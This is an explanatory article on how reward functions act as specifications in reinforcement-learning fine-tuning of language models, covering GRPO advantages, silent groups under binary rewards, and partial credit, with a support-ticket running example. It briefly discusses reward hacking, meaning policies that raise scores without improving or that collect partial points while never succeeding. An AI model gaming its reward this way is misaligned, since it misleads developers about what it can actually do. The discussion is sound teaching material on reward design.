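# Reward Functions as Specifications in Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning of Language Models

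## How a reward function trains a language model

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a language model produces attempts at a task, a reward function gives each attempt a number, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This happens late in training, after the model has been pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering it. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a freshly pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions about other capitals. Turning such a model into something useful is called post-training. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which developers grade the model's output instead of showing it what to write.

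The grading rule serves much the same purpose as a specification in ordinary engineering. It matters a good deal whether the rule gives all-or-nothing scores, gives partial credit, adds several scores together, or changes during training.

### A model that writes support tickets

Take a company that wants a model to read a customer's email and write a support ticket. The ticket has to be a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data that other software can read) with a category, an urgency and a one-sentence summary:

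```
{"category": "billing",
 "urgency": "high",
 "summary": "Customer paid the March invoice twice and wants one payment back."}
```

Format is whether the output is valid JSON with the right fields, and content is whether the category and urgency are correct. Quality is how well the summary serves the support agent who reads it. The summary "Customer has a billing issue" would be accurate for this email but nearly useless to the agent.

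Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model writes valid JSON in 5% of its attempts and gets the content right in 40%, whatever the format. It mostly answers in prose, and a sentence such as "this looks like an urgent billing problem" has the right content in the wrong form. If format and content are independent, a ticket in valid JSON is no more likely to be correct than a prose answer, and the model gets both right in 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of attempts. The figures are invented, but the situation is realistic. Verma's search agent, a model that learned to use a search engine, started out worse. Its queries were malformed, and every attempt failed the format check.

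### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, here customer emails. For each email, the policy generates several complete responses, called rollouts. It samples each token at random from its own probabilities, so the rollouts differ. The training software records the probability each token had when it was sampled. The reward function then scores every rollout, and the software compares the scores and updates the model's weights, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. The slightly changed model generates the rollouts for the next batch.

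The number of rollouts per prompt varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm that most of this literature now uses, sampled 64 per mathematics question. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used eight, and *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) used four. One reason to use fewer rollouts is the time they take to generate. The model writes them one token at a time, and in Verma's runs this usually took up the large majority of each step's time.

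Because the rollouts come from the policy, training can only reinforce what the model already writes at least sometimes. In Verma's experiments, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Similarly, in *DeepSeekMath*, majority votes over several samples became more accurate, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not rise. These were fairly small models, and larger runs may behave differently, but the results suggest that the update mostly moves probability between responses the model could already produce. This is why the 5%, 40% and 2% of the ticket model matter so much.

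### From rewards to advantages

A raw score is hard to act on. A reward of 0.7 may be excellent for a confusing email and poor for a simple one. The software needs a baseline, and the advantage of a rollout is how much better it scored than that baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops the second network and uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt:

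A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and A_i is its advantage. All the rollouts in a group answer the same email, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for one email, and the reward is 1 if the category and urgency are right and 0 otherwise, regardless of JSON. At a success rate of 40%, the most likely outcome is three successes. The group mean is then 3/8 = 0.375. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8 = 0.234, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.484. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero before rounding. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) calculates advantages this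 way. Other conventions divide by seven instead of eight when computing the variance, which would give advantages of +1.21 and −0.72.

The formula keeps only each rollout's standing relative to its group, so the advantages would be the same if the reward were 10 for success and 2 for failure. If all eight rollouts receive the same reward (a silent group), every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.

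Dividing by the standard deviation is the contested step because it inflates the advantages in lopsided groups. A lone success among eight gets +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets +1.00. Without the division, the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5, so the lone success would count 1.75 times as much instead of 2.65 times. One variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division for this reason. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that removing it has a drawback, because a hard prompt with one good answer may be exactly where the model has most to learn. Wang and colleagues report that two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, were trained without the group-level division. Hugging Face's widely used training library makes the division optional, and the *TRL documentation* warns that without it the size of the update depends on the raw scale of the reward.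 Raising the reward for a success from 1 to 10 would then make every advantage ten times larger.

### From advantages to token probabilities

For each token in a rollout, calculus gives the direction in which to change the model's weights so as to make that token more likely in its context. The update multiplies this direction by the advantage:

change in weights ∝ A_i × gradient of log(probability of the token)

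Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is greater when the advantage is larger in magnitude. In the standard form of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a ticket has the right category but a clumsy summary, the clumsy words get the same +1.29 advantage as the category.

Much of this error averages out over many rollouts. Clumsy summaries also appear in failed tickets, where their tokens get −0.77, and if they are equally common among successes and failures, the two effects cancel on average. A feature of the response becomes more common only to the extent that it correlates with a higher score. This is a problem for the content-only reward in the worked group. JSON and correct content are independent at the start, so on average this reward gives the model no push towards JSON.

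Two devices keep updates from changing the model too much. The first is the clip, which GRPO takes from PPO. It applies to the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when it was generated. With the usual setting of 0.2, the limits on this ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and its rollout has a positive advantage, that rollout stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the rollout stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 0.08. Both *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) raised the upper limit to 1.28, which leaves more room for unlikely tokens to become more likely. As Lambert points out, the ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so the clip has an effect only when the software makes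 several updates from the same rollouts.

The second device is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The software keeps a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and subtracts a multiple of that divergence from the objective. The multiplier was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.1 in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Many recent projects set it to zero, including OLMo 3, Magistral and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Without the penalty, the reward is the only part of the objective that distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

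### Where the number comes from

None of this arithmetic depends on how the reward came about. In practice there are three sources.

A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it by checking the model's output. For support tickets, a few lines of code can test whether the output parses as JSON and whether the category matches the one a human agent chose for the same email. In mathematics the program compares final answers, and in programming it runs tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, learned entirely from rules of this kind, one set for accuracy and one for format. Wang and colleagues report that its developers avoided learned reward models because they feared the policy would find ways to raise the score without getting better. Verma warns that this can happen with a program too, because even though flattery doesn't affect its score, it can still check the wrong thing.

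Another source is a reward model, a network that learns to predict human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt. In the pipeline that Wang and colleagues describe they rank four to nine at a time, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The network assigns one score to each response, and its training makes the following formula fit the recorded choices as well as possible:

P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

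When a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, which suits GRPO because it subtracts the group mean. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives because the predicted preference stands in for what people actually want. The underlying human judgements are also noisy. In an early Anthropic study that Wang and colleagues summarise, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

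The remaining source is a model judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* used Qwen3-14B, an open model, as its judge. The judge read the prompt, the response and a reference answer and gave a score from 1 to 10, which the software rescaled to between 0 and 1. Developers don't have to collect human comparisons to use a judge, and they can change its standards by editing its instructions, which often take the form of a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge is the obvious choice for deciding whether a ticket's summary is useful.

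Rule-based and learned rewards can overlap. The reward model in *DeepSeekMath* was trained on labels from a rule about answer correctness, so it approximated a checking program. The last stage of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, combined rule-based rewards with learned preference rewards.

### One number instead of a target for every token

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. If a support agent writes an example ticket of 40 tokens, the model gets 40 targets, and training raises the probability of the agent's token at each position. Reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole ticket. *DeepSeekMath* treats the two methods as the same update with different multipliers. In supervised fine-tuning, the multiplier is 1 for every token of the example response. GRPO trains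 on text the model wrote itself, and the multiplier is the advantage, which can be negative, if we ignore clipping and the KL penalty.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit of information per rollout, while supervised learning provides an amount proportional to the number of tokens. By that estimate, a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 rollouts for each provides only 320,000 bits, which a small number of parameters should be able to store. The company tested this by training an add-on of about 3 million parameters while keeping the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model frozen, and reinforcement learning worked as well as when it trained every weight. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and it carries less when passes are rare. If the ticket model earned its reward only when format and content were both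 right, and this happened in 2% of rollouts, the average rollout would carry about 0.14 bits. The researcher's post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes it as puzzling that the method works at all, given that a single number may arrive after hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Imitation is the quicker way to teach a form. One of Verma's supervised runs raised the share of correctly predicted tokens from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. But imitation needs examples, and the model picks up their surface more readily than the judgement behind them. Verma's team trained the search agent on thousands of expert traces in which a person searched, found too little and searched again. The model learned to write queries that looked right, but it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Reinforcement learning can improve a model further after imitation.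 In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised the score of a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Developers therefore often use imitation first, then reinforcement learning. A few hundred example tickets would probably raise the 5% in the running example quickly, but the example leaves them out to keep the effect of the reward visible.

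The training algorithm receives only the reward, so its updates can't account for anything the reward leaves out. *DeepSeekMath* observes that current algorithms rely completely on the reward signal, although even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps, has errors in about 20% of its labels. The support agent's needs and the database's rejection of malformed tickets can affect training only through the reward. A reward for content alone leaves the share of JSON outputs at about 5%, and a reward for JSON alone gives full marks to a tidy ticket in the wrong category. Anything the company wants from the model has to show up as a difference in score between rollouts for the same email.

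## Binary rewards and when they give no learning signal

A binary reward has two values, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the support tickets, the obvious choice is 1 if the output is valid JSON with the right category and urgency, and 0 otherwise. That is close to what the company needs, because its database rejects malformed tickets and a ticket in the wrong category goes to the wrong team. But the model initially succeeds in only 2% of its attempts, so most of its rollouts have no effect on its weights.

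### Why equal rewards cancel out

With a binary reward, a group gives no learning signal when all its rollouts fail or all succeed, because every reward then equals the group mean. The standard deviation is also zero, so the advantage formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and defines the advantages as zero in this case.

If the run has a KL penalty, the loss on the dashboard can keep moving while the reward contributes nothing, as Verma notes.

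### How often groups are silent

If the model succeeds on an email with probability p and the rollouts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a silent group is the sum:

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | In the ticket example | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | format and content both right, at the start | 85% | 72% | 27% |
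| 0.05 | format right, at the start | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.40 | content right, at the start | 1.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | both right, halfway through training | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.95 | both right, near the end | 66% | 44% | 4% |

At the start, with groups of eight, about 85 emails in 100 give the model nothing to learn from. About 14 of the other 15 produce a group with a single success. The share of groups that give no learning signal is lowest when the model succeeds half the time, and it rises again as the model gets close to succeeding every time. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports this later rise, with the share of prompts that the model always got right increasing throughout training.

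Plugging an average success rate into the formula underestimates the share of silent groups, because some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose the ticket model's 2% success rate comes entirely from one email in ten, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. Groups for the other nine emails are always silent, so the overall share of silent groups is 92% instead of 85%. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that variation in success rate between prompts can never lower this share. They measured the effect by running the open model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The average success rate was 32.5%, for which the formula gives a silent share of 56% with groups of two. The actual share was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the problems in the sample and always solved another 22.5%.

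Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the silent share for Big-Math, a much larger collection of 215,608 problems, each with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 attempts. At that model's success rates, 44% of groups of eight would be silent, falling to 32% for groups of 16 and 17% for groups of 64. The calculation treats the 11.2% of problems that Llama always or never solved as silent at any group size. This slightly overstates the silent share, since a problem with no successes in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of 1%.

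### How strong the update is in a mixed group

When a group contains both successes and failures, the update has a simple form. Let k of the G rollouts succeed. The group mean is μ = k/G and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)), so each success has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and each failure has −μ/σ. Write s₊ for the average log-probability gradient of the successful rollouts and s₋ for that of the failed ones. The successes make up a fraction μ of the group and the failures 1 − μ, so the average of advantage times gradient is:

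g = μ × ((1 − μ)/σ) × s₊ − (1 − μ) × (μ/σ) × s₋ = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

The last step uses μ(1 − μ) = σ². The update thus moves the model away from its wrong responses and towards its right ones, with the step multiplied by the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Li, Lan and Qi had already derived the same form, with the clip included, in *When Right Meets Wrong* (March 2026).

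For groups of eight, σ is 0.33 with one success, 0.48 with three and 0.50 with four. A lone success gets a larger advantage than each success in an even split, but its group produces a smaller update overall because it has only one success. Without the division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. It is then 0.11 for a group with one success and 0.25 for an even split, so unbalanced groups contribute even less relative to balanced ones.

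Bay and Yearick's claim that σ is exactly the size of the update holds in their simplified model, where each prompt has a single parameter and the contrast between right and wrong answers, s₊ − s₋, always has length 1. In a language model, that length varies from prompt to prompt, so σ alone doesn't determine the size of the update. Their version of the identity also covers only the first update on a fresh batch, without clipping or a KL penalty.

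The identity leads to a rule for group size. Averaged over many random groups, the multiplier approaches √(p(1 − p)) as groups get larger. A group of size G reaches a fraction of roughly 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)) of that limit, so coming within a fraction ε of it takes about:

G ≥ 1 / (8 × ε × p(1 − p))

A prompt that the model solves half the time needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of the limit by exact calculation, and a prompt it solves 5% of the time needs 69. The approximate formula gives 10 and 53, so it is too low for hard prompts. For the ticket model, which solves its prompt 2% of the time, a group of eight reaches only 36% of the limit by exact calculation. These figures measure how close a group's update comes to that of a very large group, not whether 69 rollouts for one hard prompt are a better use of computing time than eight rollouts each for eight or nine prompts.

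### Runs with almost no successes

Success is especially rare when a binary reward requires many things at once. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to answer questions about heart health (*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, 2026). A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria specific to the question. The researchers logged six answers to one question at each of 1,000 training steps and calculated what each answer would have received under several different rewards. Under a pass/fail reward, which requires an answer to meet every desirable criterion and no undesirable one, 21 of the 6,000 answers would have passed. The answers that failed included some that had earned 92%, 89% and 88% of the available points.

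Even if each of the 21 passes fell in a different group, at least 979 of the 1,000 steps would have had a group with no learning signal. This is unsurprising for a long checklist, because an answer with an independent 80% chance of meeting each of 18 criteria has only a 1.8% chance of meeting all of them. But the researchers didn't train a model on the pass/fail reward, and the 6,000 answers came from training with a different one. The figures therefore show how rarely those answers would have passed, but the effect of pass/fail training on a model's final accuracy remains unmeasured.

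In his first serious attempt at reinforcement learning, Verma gave a base model a task far beyond its ability and scored it with an exact checker. The reward was 0.000 at all 156 steps. Every answer in every group was wrong, so more steps would not have helped unless the model happened to get one right. Learning began only after he switched to an easier task. He now samples a few groups before each run to check that some contain both right and wrong answers, and he decides in advance when to stop if no successes appear.

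A later run of Verma's looked almost as bad. A 32-billion-parameter model was learning competition mathematics from a binary reward, with eight attempts per problem. The reward and the loss were both exactly zero on about 70% of steps, and Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before he looked at the other steps. Those had an average reward of 0.48, and he reports that the model was learning steadily from them.

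The 0.48 average shows that the mixed groups gave a strong signal, but an average alone can't show improvement. If every problem had been equally hard, a run with 70% all-wrong steps would have averaged at most about 0.15 on the rest, so the model evidently failed completely on most problems and did fairly well on a minority.

The average reward can't distinguish this run from a dead one, so Verma recommends logging the share of silent groups from the first step, split into all-right and all-wrong. The split matters because a high total is ambiguous. It can mean that the prompts are too hard or that the model has mastered them. He reads the figure together with accuracy on held-out problems:

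- If the reward is flat, most groups are silent and held-out accuracy is flat too, the reward or the data needs to change.
- If most groups are silent but held-out accuracy is rising, the model is learning from the mixed minority and the run should continue.
- If many groups are still mixed, a flat reward may only be a delay. In his runs the curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

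### Larger groups

The most direct remedy is to generate more rollouts per prompt. Going from 8 to 64 rollouts cuts the share of the ticket model's groups that give no learning signal from 85% to 27%, but generation takes eight times as much compute per email. Nie and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K for 200 steps with groups of four rollouts, and it averaged 28.4% on the test set, barely above its starting 25.5%. With groups of eight, it reached 81.7%. The two runs also differed in their limits on response length and in how many rollouts went into each update, so group size may not explain the whole gain.

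Sampling more rollouts for every prompt wastes compute, because prompts of medium difficulty already produce groups with both correct and incorrect answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder prompts more rollouts and easier ones fewer. Extra rollouts don't help if the model has no chance of solving a prompt, because the probability that all G rollouts fail is (1 − 0)^G = 1 for any G.

### Discarding silent groups

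*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps the group size fixed and discards groups that give no learning signal. The system samples 16 responses for each problem in a batch, drops every problem whose responses are all right or all wrong, and samples more problems until the batch is full. Every update therefore uses the same number of mixed groups. In ordinary GRPO, that number falls as the model improves, which makes the updates noisier. The reward in these experiments was +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise, which produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

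The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-32B by adding their techniques one at a time and measuring accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition exam. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step. The exam has only 30 problems, so this gain equals two to three more problems solved, averaged over 32 attempts at each. Because the researchers tried only one order, the gain may depend on the techniques already in place.

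Dynamic sampling requires extra generation. For the ticket model at the start, only 15% of groups are mixed, so each usable group takes about 6.7 attempts, or 54 rollouts. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts with Big-Math's spread of difficulty, and dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples as ordinary GRPO. *DAPO* argues that the effect on wall-clock time is smaller, because a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes. In its experiments, the model reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

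*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the opposite. Accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the run without it, though it needed more compute per step. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones for comparison. That rule would differ from the one in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops whole groups, so the result may reflect this implementation more than the method.

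*Reinforce-Ada* raises a more basic objection, that filtering creates no signal for hard prompts and just replaces them with prompts of medium difficulty. Training then concentrates on prompts the model can already answer correctly some of the time. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) partly compensates by increasing the advantage of correct responses to hard prompts that survive the filter, which takes fewer than 30 lines of code. This still requires at least one correct response to the prompt.

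### A fixed reference instead of the group mean

Nie and colleagues change the baseline and keep the sampling the same. Their sign advantage is A = 2r − 1, so a success always gets +1 and a failure always gets −1, regardless of how the other rollouts scored. This is the same as subtracting a fixed 0.5 from the reward, instead of the group mean, and doubling the result. Every group then gives a learning signal, with no extra generation.

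Experiments compared the sign advantage with the group-mean advantage by training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with groups of four, repeating each 200-step run with seven random seeds. In one group-mean run logged in detail, 69% of groups gave no learning signal. Average test accuracy was 73.8% with the sign advantage and 28.4% with the group mean, and the worst sign run (64.6%) beat the best group-mean run (30.6%). The gap was smaller with groups of eight, where accuracy was 85.8% with the sign advantage and 81.7% with the group mean.

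The headline gap of 45 points probably exaggerates how much more mathematics the model learned. In a separate test on 200 similar problems, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per response, the untrained model got 81.4% right on the first attempt, so its 25.5% in the main test must owe a lot to the test conditions. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, and the checker looked for the answer after a particular delimiter. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish within the limit and put the answer after the delimiter. On the separate test, the sign advantage reached 93.2% and the group mean 85.3%, a real but much smaller difference.

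The results also didn't transfer reliably to MATH-500, a set of harder problems. With groups of eight, the sign advantage averaged 29.3% over three runs, compared with 32.3% for the group mean. The individual sign runs scored 43.4%, 21.4% and 23.2%, so the method was much less stable there. Nie and colleagues didn't compare it with dynamic sampling.

### What a model can learn from failures alone

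When every response in a group is wrong, the sign advantage lowers the probability of all of them. Probabilities add up to 1, so the lost probability must move to other responses, but nothing in the group indicates which ones. If eight prose answers fail, the update makes that kind of prose less likely, and the probability may move to valid JSON, broken JSON or different prose.

Nie and colleagues prove that the effect nevertheless helps on average. Averaged over the all-wrong groups the model might produce, the push raises the success rate and is proportional to (1 − p)^(G−1) × ∇p, where ∇p is the gradient of the success rate. Pushing down every wrong response in proportion to its frequency lowers the total probability of a wrong response, so the probability of a right one rises by the same amount.

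However, ∇p equals p times the average log-probability gradient of the successful responses, so it shrinks as the success rate p falls. At p = 0.02 the helpful average update is small, but each all-wrong group still gets full −1 advantages, so its update is mostly noise, and entirely noise at p = 0. This fits the result for Qwen3.5-2B, the weakest model in the study, which scored 17.4% both before and after training with the sign advantage.

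Subtracting the group mean also loses less signal than the number of groups with identical rewards suggests. Averaged over all groups, including these, the sign advantage gives an update of 2∇p, while subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives (1 − 1/G)∇p. For any one prompt, the two updates point in the same direction, because larger updates from the mixed groups make up for the groups that contribute nothing. Bay and Yearick similarly show that subtracting the group mean is the same, up to a constant, as comparing each rollout with the average of the others, a baseline that doesn't bias the update. So a fixed reference gives the model no additional information, on average, about what a right answer looks like. It can still help by changing the size and noisiness of the steps, which may matter a good deal in a run of only 200 steps.

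### Are two values the problem?

Binary rewards can provide a learning signal. *DAPO* took a model from near 0% to 50% on AIME with a reward for right or wrong answers, plus a penalty for excessive length. A group of responses gives no signal when its rewards are all equal and the baseline is the group mean. This can also happen with non-binary rewards, such as when a judge gives all eight summaries in a group 7 out of 10. Having only two possible values makes ties much more likely, and partial credit helps by breaking them.

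But changing the baseline or the group size doesn't solve everything, as an older result makes clear. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied the expected gradient for a prompt, meaning the average over all possible rollouts. They proved that for any reward between −1 and 1:

size of expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

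L is the length of the response in tokens, and γ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. If nearly all of the model's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the expected gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is very low. The researchers show that the same problem affects PPO, which doesn't use a group mean. Since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the size of the gradient, a large standard deviation in reward doesn't guarantee fast learning.

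They then looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets had many prompts whose rewards were low and almost constant, and reinforcement learning barely improved the results on those prompts. A short round of supervised fine-tuning helped, while a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output didn't fix the problem. On some datasets, supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised fine-tuning on all of them.

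*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends the argument to learned reward models. However accurate a reward model is, training is slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy produces. A reward model that works well for one policy can therefore work badly for another. The ticket reward also depends on the policy in this way. It gives no learning signal in 85% of groups when the model succeeds 2% of the time, but in under 1% of groups when the model succeeds half the time.

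The remedy depends on how often the model succeeds. If it occasionally succeeds but its groups are too small to capture those successes, more rollouts or better sampling will recover the signal. If it almost never succeeds, the expected gradient itself is tiny, and the developer has to supply something new, such as a few examples to imitate, easier tasks, or a reward that distinguishes between failures.

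### What binary rewards do well

The average of a binary reward is hard to misread. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an average of 0.30 means that 30% of the tickets passed. With a graded score, the same average could mean that a few tickets were excellent or that all of them were poor.

A binary reward also gives no credit for near misses, so the model can't collect partial points while it keeps failing at the task. Verma warns that any reward with a range encourages models to collect points this way. For some requirements, a near miss is worth nothing. For example, the company's database can't use a ticket with even one missing bracket.

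All of this assumes that the check is correct. With only two reward values, any error in the check gives a response the opposite of the reward it should get. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number, which software can compare reliably. For example, if the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the rewritten problem asked for a + b + c. *DAPO* also found that counting responses that ran past the length limit as failures misled the training, because the reasoning up to that point could be sound. Leaving those responses out of the update raised accuracy on AIME from 30% to 36%.

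A binary reward also doesn't distinguish between better and worse successes. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based only on final answers, its average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 40% to 56%, but its responses also grew from about 5,700 to 6,900 tokens and still contained many steps of little value. Ticket summaries would have a similar problem. Once the model gets the JSON, category and urgency right every time, every response in a group earns a 1 and the group gives no learning signal, even if one summary is "Customer has a billing issue" and another is one the support agent can use.

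## Continuous rewards and partial credit

A continuous reward has many possible values, so it can give partial credit by scoring a partly right response higher than an entirely wrong one. For the support tickets, the reward could be the share of the three fields that are right. A ticket with the correct category and a good summary but the wrong urgency then scores 2/3 instead of 0. A program can check the category and urgency, but a judge model would have to decide whether the summary is acceptable.

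### Common forms

The formula depends on what the task produces:

| Form | Formula | Score for a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | tests passed / tests run | 9 of 10 tests: 0.90 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 2 × shared words / (words in response + words in reference) | "March invoice" for "April invoice": 0.50 |
| Numerical closeness | e^(−relative error) | 110 for 100: 0.90 |
| Intersection over union | area two boxes share / area they cover together | equal boxes that half overlap: 0.33 |

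F1 combines precision (the share of the response's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the response). *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) includes numerical closeness in its reward and defines relative error as |guess − answer| / max(|answer|, 1). Intersection over union suits tasks where the model draws a box around an object in an image.

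These near misses aren't equally valuable. A box that mostly covers the object is mostly right, and Verma considers this the safest of the four because the score is essentially the goal itself. But in a word problem, a model that answers 110 instead of 100 may have made a small slip or used the wrong method and happened to get close, and the formula gives 0.90 either way.

### Telling wrong answers apart

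Suppose the ticket model has learned to write JSON but makes mistakes on one email. Of its eight tickets for that email, none has all three fields right, one has two right, three have one right and four have none. A binary reward gives every ticket 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the reward is instead the share of correct fields, the group mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.23. The best ticket then gets an advantage of +1.98, the three with one correct field get +0.54, and the other four get −0.90, so the model can learn from the email even though it has never handled it correctly.

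Partial credit breaks ties only between responses that differ in what it measures. At the start of the running example, 95% of responses are prose, so a program that reads fields from JSON finds nothing in them. If none of the eight responses is valid JSON, they all score 0 with or without partial credit.

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer questions about long conversations using a bank of stored facts. Their GPU had room for groups of only four rollouts. At first, the task reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It stayed at 0 for several hundred steps, and the model received only a bonus of up to 0.2 for correct formatting. After they switched to word-overlap F1, the task reward was 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

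One of their examples suggests why exact match failed so completely. The question was which music service the user had been using, and the reference answer was "Spotify". A trained model answered, "You have been using Spotify lately to listen to indie and alternative rock music." This is correct, but it scores 0 on exact match and only 2 × 1 / (14 + 1) = 0.13 on F1. So F1 rewarded the model for including the right word, and rewarded it more if the answer was shorter.

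The new signal didn't lead to much learning. With three training sets, F1 rose from 0.119 to between 0.120 and 0.131 on one benchmark, and from 0.141 to between 0.147 and 0.155 on another. Even these gains are doubtful, because averaging the paper's scores for each question type, weighted by the number of questions, gives 0.120 on the first benchmark for the model with the reported 0.131. The study is good evidence that F1 can produce differences in reward where exact match produces none, but it doesn't show that the model learned much from those differences.

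When exact match does give a signal, F1 can be a worse reward. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained search agents with PPO and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The agent trained on exact match averaged 0.422 on exact match and 0.496 on F1. The agent trained on F1 averaged 0.391 and 0.471, so it did worse even on the measure it was trained on. As training went on, it gave answers less often, although the answers it did give stayed about as accurate.

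Xu and colleagues attribute this collapse to missing and wrong answers both scoring 0. But that is equally true under exact match, and a wrong answer often gets partial credit under F1, so the explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two rewards. Subtracting 0.1 for failing to search and 0.1 for failing to answer fixed the collapse, raising the F1 agent to 0.429 on exact match and 0.525 on F1. The comparison doesn't include an exact-match agent with the same penalties, so it is unclear whether the final lead comes from F1 or the penalties.

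### A higher score for a worse policy

Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose the reward is the fraction of a ticket's three fields that are correct. One policy gets all three right on 40% of emails and receives zero reward on the rest, so its average reward is 0.40. Another policy always gets exactly two right, so its average is 0.67. If a ticket needs all three fields correct to be usable, the second policy scores higher even though it never produces a usable ticket.

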